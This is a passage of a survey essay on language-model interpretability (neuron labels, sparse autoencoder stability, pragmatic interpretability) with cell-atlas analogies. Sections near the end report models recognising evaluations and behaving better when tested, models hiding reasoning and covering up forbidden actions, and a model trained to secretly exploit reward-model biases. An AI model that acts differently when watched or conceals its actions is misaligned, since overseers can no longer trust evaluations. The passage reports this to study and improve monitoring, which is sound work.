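Most labels for neurons are based on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron mix hacking with the Bible, but its output is the same for both. An automatic explanation based on those texts did not mention the name.

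To read an output vector, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic's interpretability team. The lens estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, if someone nudged the residual stream in a given direction. For each layer $\ell$ it uses one matrix:

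$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial r_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $r_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $r_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction stands for a table of how much each number at the end changes when each number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Taking the average over many tokens in 1,000 prompts removes most of what is peculiar to any one context. The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that turns its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying gives

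$$W_U\, J_\ell\, w_j$$

and the highest-scoring tokens describe what the neuron adds. The John neuron works through its negative pole, so for that one the relevant vector is $-w_j$.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

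This is good evidence that outputs are less mixed than triggers. But a clean output may not be very informative, since the entry "John" would not show whether a text was about software or scripture. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers, so the 1% figure is probably most meaningful for later layers.

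The J-lens is new and still changing. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than an older method did at all 11 layers tested. That may be partly because the J-lens is meant to pick up words the model could use later, not just the next one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

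### How many neurons matter at once

A readable neuron is of limited use if every prediction also depends on all the others. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

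For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This supports Cammarata's practice of giving strong activations more weight, because the weak ones that make a neuron look mixed have relatively little effect.

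Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and clustered these patterns into "modes", each a distinct role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Also, because a clustering algorithm produces the modes, researchers still have to decide how finely to divide a neuron's roles, even though the neurons themselves are given.

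AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. That is a fairly easy test, since almost any description of a Colorado neuron would separate passages about Colorado from passages about cooking. Tigges and colleagues also removed neurons and replaced their activations with ones that a model had predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the restorable damage. The agents could write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which suggests that the descriptions capture more than a few memorable examples. Goodfire has put the results online in a neuron atlas.

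All the sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group posting on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token.

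| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Agents could plausibly describe them all, but someone who wanted to account for one token almost completely would have to consult 286,000 entries. Part of the twentyfold increase may come from the loss budget, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss allows them less absolute error. This seems very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

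The inneratom-ai group also found a problem with measuring neurons inside experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. A marker gene would likewise look more precise than it is if it were tested only on cells already separated by type.

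inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. In that model, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The model is therefore less sparse than the 7.8% figure suggests, but most of its neurons are still dispensable on any one token. These results don't test whether each neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% estimate. The group invited Goodfire to respond, but Goodfire does not appear to have replied publicly so far.

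The number of neurons needed is far smaller for a narrow task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the choice between "have" and "has", kept the highest scorers, and set all the others to their average activation. If $D$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

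$$\frac{D(\text{circuit}) - D(\text{nothing kept})}{D(\text{whole model}) - D(\text{nothing kept})}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to 1, and circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. This does not conflict with the counts in the table, because these neurons only have to account for one choice in simple sentences, while the counts cover everything that goes into predicting ordinary text.

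Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had wrongly treated the individual numbers in the block's output, $m$, as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations $h_j$ instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the model applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives the individual $h_j$ a special status that the numbers in $m$ lack. A better way of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Their main comparison used one published set of SAEs, but they report that tests on two Gemma 2 models with a different set also support their conclusions. Better SAEs than those tested might still outperform neurons.

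### Which texts the labels come from

A neuron may look clean because the texts used to study it were ordinary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire used, and argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected. The post proposes testing on gibberish, "glitch" tokens that provoke strange behaviour, prompts designed to defeat safety training, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

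The post reports no experiments, but the worry is reasonable. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Biologists have a similar problem with cell states, because an atlas of healthy tissue may not show what the same cells do during an infection.

Some evidence shows that neuron labels can be useful outside everyday text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had trained to have them. These results do not cover gibberish or glitch tokens, where a neuron's label seems most likely to fail.

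### The parts of a model that have no neurons

Even a perfect list of neurons would leave out much of the network. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, has no neurons in this sense, and the residual stream is a running total with no units of its own. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream and not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

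If Linsefors is right, this view and the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues could both be correct about different parts of the same model. The neurons would be readable one by one, while the residual stream they write to would still need something like a dictionary. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects such a division. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes the feed-forward blocks as fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

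## The view that categories depend on the method

The residual stream has no natural units, so anyone cataloguing it has to choose a kind of SAE, a width, a number of features per token and a collection of texts. A random seed then sets the starting weights. If the resulting list of features changes a great deal with these choices, it is partly a product of the method. The more plausible version of this view is that the model limits which lists are good but does not determine a single best one. The evidence below rules out the extreme version, in which the model contributes almost nothing to the list.

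### Two training runs, two lists

The simplest test is to change only the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

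Comparing more runs reduced the share of features found in only one run, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in just one. Many of these were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

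The features found also depend on the dictionary's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from one into another. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary reduced a smaller one's error, the feature carried new information. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already captured that information. Features with no counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 were usually new, and the 1,536-wide dictionary had 657 such features relative to the 768-wide one, including a feature for "make sure".

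Large dictionaries can combine concepts, which is a harder problem for the idea of a fixed stock of concepts than the omissions expected of small dictionaries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can list all six, and it needs two features to describe a blue square. A larger one can list the nine combinations and describe the same square with one feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't cover this example, because the theorem requires every combination of concepts to occur and nothing here is both blue and red.

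Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein was described as a combination of science, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and a few others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that its parts do not. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of width is subjective, and they are unsure whether a canonical list exists.

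The amount of training text also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B shared 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% of their features with one trained on 500 million. The SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one long before their features matched, so reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether the features are still changing.

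### How often a feature comes back

A comparison of two runs gives one number for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each feature, so they trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. If $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $k$, the estimated probability of reappearance is

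$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}, \qquad N = 95$$

The term after the sum is 1 if run $k$ has any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four).

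The average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. This is better than Paulo and Belrose's result, probably in part because the dictionary was narrower and features only had to match in the decoder. Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The kind of SAE made a large difference. The table compares designs that use similar numbers of features per token.

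| Kind of SAE | Features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty (the 2023 recipe) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the largest 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the largest, trained at several limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable design is also the least accurate. A cataloguer therefore can't choose a design by its stability score alone, because a method that always returned the same poor list would get a perfect score.

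Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable entries fell sharply, so the stability of the ordinary dictionaries must come largely from what the model learned. Automatic explanations could still score highly on the random network, so a convincing label is rather weak evidence that an entry is real.

### Many axes for one plane

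Features from one run can fail to reappear in another even when both runs have found the same thing. One reason is basis ambiguity, which means that different sets of directions can describe the same space equally well. For example, any dot on a sheet of paper can be described as some amount of east plus some amount of north, or as some amount of north-east plus some amount of south-east. A dot 3 units east and 1 unit north of the centre is also 2.83 units north-east plus 1.41 units south-east. Both descriptions are exact, and nothing about the sheet favours either pair of directions.

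Sparsity often resolves the ambiguity. If nearly every dot lay due east or due north of the centre, the first pair would need one arrow per dot and the second would need two. But if the dots lie in all directions, neither pair has an advantage. The ambiguity also gets worse with more dimensions. In the drawing, each arrow is 45 degrees from the nearest arrow in the other pair, a cosine of 0.71, so the two would just pass as a match. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can describe the same space even when no axis in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any axis in the other, so none of the features would pass a matching test.

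Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations to test whether this could produce the pattern they had found. Of 100 concepts in a 32-dimensional space, 80 each had their own direction and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance.

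The unstable features of GPT-2 behave somewhat similarly. The region they span in one run is a good approximation of the region they span in another. Its effective dimension is 59 to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. That is still more than 450 dimensions, whereas a plane has two. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

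If basis ambiguity is common, the stable features may be doubtful too. In a crowded region, a new run might always contain some direction within 0.7 of the old one without having found the same feature. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured crowding as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected isolated features to be more repeatable, but a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time.

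The matches nevertheless seem to be genuine. A stable feature and its match in another run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was 0.03 or less. The test did not cover the unstable features, so this result is compatible with basis ambiguity among them. The share of stable features still depended heavily on the sparsity setting. It was 64% with 64 features per token, 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256, partly because most features in that last dictionary never became active.

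### Concepts without a single direction

A concept such as hue has no obvious dividing points, and models seem to represent some such concepts as curves or curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop, and that colours, years and temperatures also form smooth shapes. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

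An SAE can describe a loop with a few features that together span the flat space containing it, or with many local features that each cover part of it. If the SAE uses one feature at a time and spaces $n$ directions evenly around a circle of radius 1, the worst reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 0.5 for six directions and 0.26 for twelve. Rotating all the directions together by any angle leaves this error unchanged. For hue, one run could therefore learn red, yellow and green while another learned orange, lime and turquoise, and both would reconstruct the data equally well. Days of the week are easier because the data contain seven separate points, and a good set of directions will line up with them.

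The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mixed the two solutions. In representing years, most of them had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Neither kind of feature means much alone. Bhalla and colleagues therefore want interpretability researchers to treat whole shapes as the basic units. They look for these shapes by finding features that are regularly active together or regularly exclude one another. This way, they found a shape they had not known about, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They regard the method as a workaround, since features with mixed roles blur the groups.

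### Pooling across seeds

When runs disagree by accident, a cataloguer can keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, leaving out any whose similarity to a feature already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 features that had reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much of the variance. Automatic explanations of its features scored slightly better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information. Some features became less repeatable during the final training, which suggests that the unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

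Biologists do much the same with clusters, because the Leiden algorithm also depends on a random seed. In *Cell-State-Specific Drug Responses are Associated With Differences in Signaling Network Wiring*, 1,000 runs on the same protein measurements gave between 7 and 12 clusters, with nine in about 70% of runs. *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* describes using a vote among runs to assign 121,894 lung cells to clusters. At the chosen setting, 983 of 1,000 runs gave six clusters, and each cell went to the cluster that most of those runs assigned it to. The researchers had picked that setting partly for its stability, which makes the agreement less impressive.

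Pooling runs removes the influence of the seed but not of anything the runs share, such as the text, the layer and the kind of SAE. Runs can also agree on categories that miss real distinctions. Yu, Xu and colleagues (*scICER*, 2026) found six stable clusters in a test dataset with known labels, but these merged different kinds of T cell. They had to isolate a merged cluster and run the procedure on it again to separate the kinds.

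### Gradients, software and stressed cells

Different software can also give different clusters for the same cells. Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, ran the same cells through Seurat and Scanpy, the two most popular packages, at their default settings. Agreement between the two sets of clusters was 0.53, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The packages had already diverged at an earlier step, when each selected the most variable genes. Only 22% of the genes selected by either package were selected by both. When Rich and colleagues gave both packages the same graph and the same settings, their Leiden clusters were identical, so much of the disagreement came from defaults that many users probably never examine. *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics*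 reports that, in one group's experience, reanalyzing published datasets often gives 20% more or fewer clusters, and only 50 to 70% of the cell-type assignments are equivalent.

Some of this would happen even with perfect software, because many cells lie on a continuum. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* combined the gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour of individual brain cells. It found that the broad families were mostly well separated but that cells varied continuously within them. The study compares cell types to the few broad leaves of a banana tree rather than the many small leaves of an olive tree. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* found continuously connected clusters in most of its subclasses. According to *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, many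 of the finer boundaries also vary with the kind of measurement.

Dividing a gradient can still make sense. Suppose cells are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to the activity of some set of genes. If a biologist cuts the line into $k$ equal groups and describes each cell by the middle of its group, the variance left unexplained is $1/k^2$ of the original. Three groups leave about 11% and four leave about 6%, so a colleague who knows a cell's group in either division knows most of the information about its position. But the error falls smoothly as $k$ rises, so the data don't single out a natural number of groups. If there were three separate types, the error would drop sharply at three groups and barely fall after that. The best places to cut also change if another laboratory happens to collect more cells from one end of the line.

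Biologists can often tell a real boundary between cell types from a gradient. *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types* fits an S-shaped curve to a gene's activity along the path from one cluster to the next. A steep curve indicates a real boundary, and a gentle one indicates a gradient. So we can't conclude that all boundaries are conventional just because some are.

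Other categories are mistakes produced by the method. The enzymes used to break up tissue can switch on stress genes, and the resulting state can look like a cell type. *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing* reports that immune cells from the brain showed a false activation pattern when researchers digested the tissue without inhibitors. *Comparative Toxicotranscriptomics of Single Cell RNA-Seq and Conventional RNA-Seq* cites an earlier dataset in which one whole cluster consisted mainly of such artefacts. Such a cluster would probably reappear every time someone reran the algorithm, because the stress is in the data. Only a different way of preparing the tissue would expose it. The comparable check for dictionaries is to change the texts or the kind of SAE as well as the seed.

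### Whether only minor features are unstable

A defender of the fixed stock can reply that the unstable features, those that come and go, hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

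The reply works less well in other cases. In GPT-2, some 40% of the features fall between the two extremes, reappearing in some runs but not in others. The unstable share also ranges from 0.5% in one Gemma-2 2B dictionary to 47% in one Pythia-160M dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of unshared features were active more often than the average feature shared by all nine runs. And if Bhalla and colleagues are right, an unstable feature may be part of something important, such as the model's representation of time.

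Removal tests also measure average effects on ordinary text, so a rare concept may barely change the result, however much it matters when it occurs. Rare cell types pose the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues found a stable division of pancreas cells into nine clusters that agreed well with the known types overall. But for the five types that each made up less than 1% of the cells, only about a fifth of the cells grouped with a type belonged to it.

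## The view that a useful map need not be complete

The dispute over whether a list of features reflects the model or the method matters less to people who only want to use the list. Several prominent interpretability researchers would now judge a catalogue by whether it helps people predict or change what a model does, and they accept that it will leave a lot out. Getting the same dictionary from every seed would be neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

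### How Google DeepMind lost interest in better dictionaries

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. At first it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of features. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda says he didn't learn much from the first half of 2024. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered.

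The team then tried SAEs on tasks with a measurable result, such as recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. The obvious rival was a linear probe, which gives each number in the activation $h$ a weight and turns the total into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the strengths of a few features instead of $h$. The team expected it to handle unfamiliar requests better, since a classifier built from a few readable concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) report in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that the plain probes did better, and the team cut back its SAE research.

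*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets under difficult conditions. SAE probes won on some datasets but did worse on average, and adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

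The example that Nanda returns to most is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, gives the figures. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers took pairs of prompts, one announcing a fictional scenario and the other a real one, and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction for "this is a test". They then steered the model away from that direction while it worked:

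$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \beta v$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved up to 8 or 9% of the time. Random directions had neither effect. Even then the model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, so the audit didn't uncover a secretly dangerous model. But it did show that the score of zero was partly due to the model recognising the tests. SAEs, which many researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not beat the simple subtraction.

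Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want. The same is roughly true of cells. A biologist who wants to count one familiar kind of cell can stain for a marker or two and doesn't need an atlas. The comparison is an inference, but it suggests that a catalogue should help people who don't yet know what to look for, and shouldn't have to beat a purpose-built detector for every entry.

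In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues turned these lessons into a policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then find a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. Researchers should try the simplest methods first. Exploratory work is still welcome, but after about two weeks the team aims to look for a task that validates it. They call full reverse engineering one bet among several and want to judge it by the same kind of results, though they don't claim it is impossible.

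A critical forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that work will then survive because it beat a benchmark, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also point out that a task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal someone else has hidden in a model. This answers much of the criticism, though a catalogue is hard to validate in two weeks. Atlas builders, for example, could not have said in advance which laboratories would use their work, or for what.

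### Anthropic's change of priorities

The Anthropic team that published the 2023 dictionaries has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim was once to explain models fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

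One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that only reads text will probably miss more as this continues. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

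Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Like DeepMind's decision, Anthropic's is about which research will give useful results soonest, so it is only weak evidence on whether a complete catalogue could exist.

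### Descriptions on demand

A dictionary can describe an activation only with the entries it has. Newer tools write a fresh description each time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model for this. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few paragraphs, $t$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers

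$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2$$

where $R(t)$ is the rebuilt activation. This is the reconstruction loss of an SAE with English in the middle instead of a list of features.

The loss does not require the English to make sense, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer to write summaries of the text leading up to the activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction, with a penalty that helps keep them readable. Reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in activations after the first stage and 60–80% after the second.

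In one test, an AI agent had to find out why a corrupted version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which are the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases secretly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a grader. The verbalizer was also trained on ordinary text, but its descriptions included that idea and sometimes the fictitious Oxford study in the documents. Agents that used the verbalizer could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data.

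The comparison slightly favors the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the corrupted model and may have added some of its own knowledge to the descriptions. Its success also depended on which layer it read, since a version trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents, so the SAE's gap here came at least partly from the choice of training text.

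Verbalizers' descriptions can also contain fabricated details. A description of a passage on Korean history might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could only check claims about the text. False claims about a model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch because there is no record to check them against. Training a model to answer open questions about an activation, as in *LatentQA*, doesn't remove the problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes produced confident but fabricated answers based on the question.

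*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method, Concept Lens, that leaves less room for invention. The J-lens can pick out "black" from an activation but has no entry for "black hole". Concept Lens takes high-ranking words from the J-lens and has the model complete them into phrases that fit the context. It then gets a direction for each phrase by asking the model to keep the phrase in mind while it reads a fixed sentence about the capital of France. Finally, it ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original activation.

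Gong and colleagues tested this on five models, using 2,400 puzzles whose solution depends on an unstated intermediate concept. The method ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for a method that relies on a list of concepts fixed in advance. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. So the method usually ranks the right phrase highly when it is among the candidates, and fails mostly because it was never included. A good catalogue might supply some of the missing candidates.

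### What a fixed list is still good for

Each entry in a dictionary keeps the same number and direction for as long as the dictionary is in use, so anyone can compare how often feature 8970 was active last month and this month. The verbalizer samples its words, so the same activation can get a different description each time, and two descriptions may or may not mean the same thing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this when they measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected a test. They took 50 tokens from each transcript, had a language model grade the descriptions, and counted the transcript if any of the 50 mentioned an evaluation. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model had never voiced a suspicion. But the threshold of one mention in 50 was arbitrary, and on one test the method counted fewer transcripts than those in which the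 model voiced suspicion. They consider the figures useful for comparing conditions, but not as estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested.

To get even these figures, they had to fix a definition and a grader, which amounts to a catalogue with one entry. Following a hundred such concepts through several versions of a model would require a hundred definitions and a record of every change to them. The two approaches can also be combined. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which argues that pragmatic and ambitious researchers both miss something, presents Predictive Concept Decoders. These pass an activation through a short list of learned concepts before a language model answers questions about it, so each answer must be based on concepts that people can inspect.

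### Placing new cells on an old map

Biologists rarely ask whether an atlas is complete before using it to identify new cells. Reference mapping places the new cells in the atlas's space, and label transfer then names each one after the labelled cells around it.

The analyst first prepares the new data with the same genes and normalisation as the atlas. The atlas's fitted model, which may be a set of principal components or a neural network, then assigns each new cell a position. Many methods also make a small correction for the new laboratory's batch effect. The atlas cells stay where they are, so two laboratories that map their samples separately can still compare results.

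Next, the software finds the $k$ nearest atlas cells and lets them vote. If neighbour $i$ has label $y_i$ and a weight $w_i$ that shrinks with distance, the support for label $y$ is

$$P(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad u = 1 - \max_y P(y)$$

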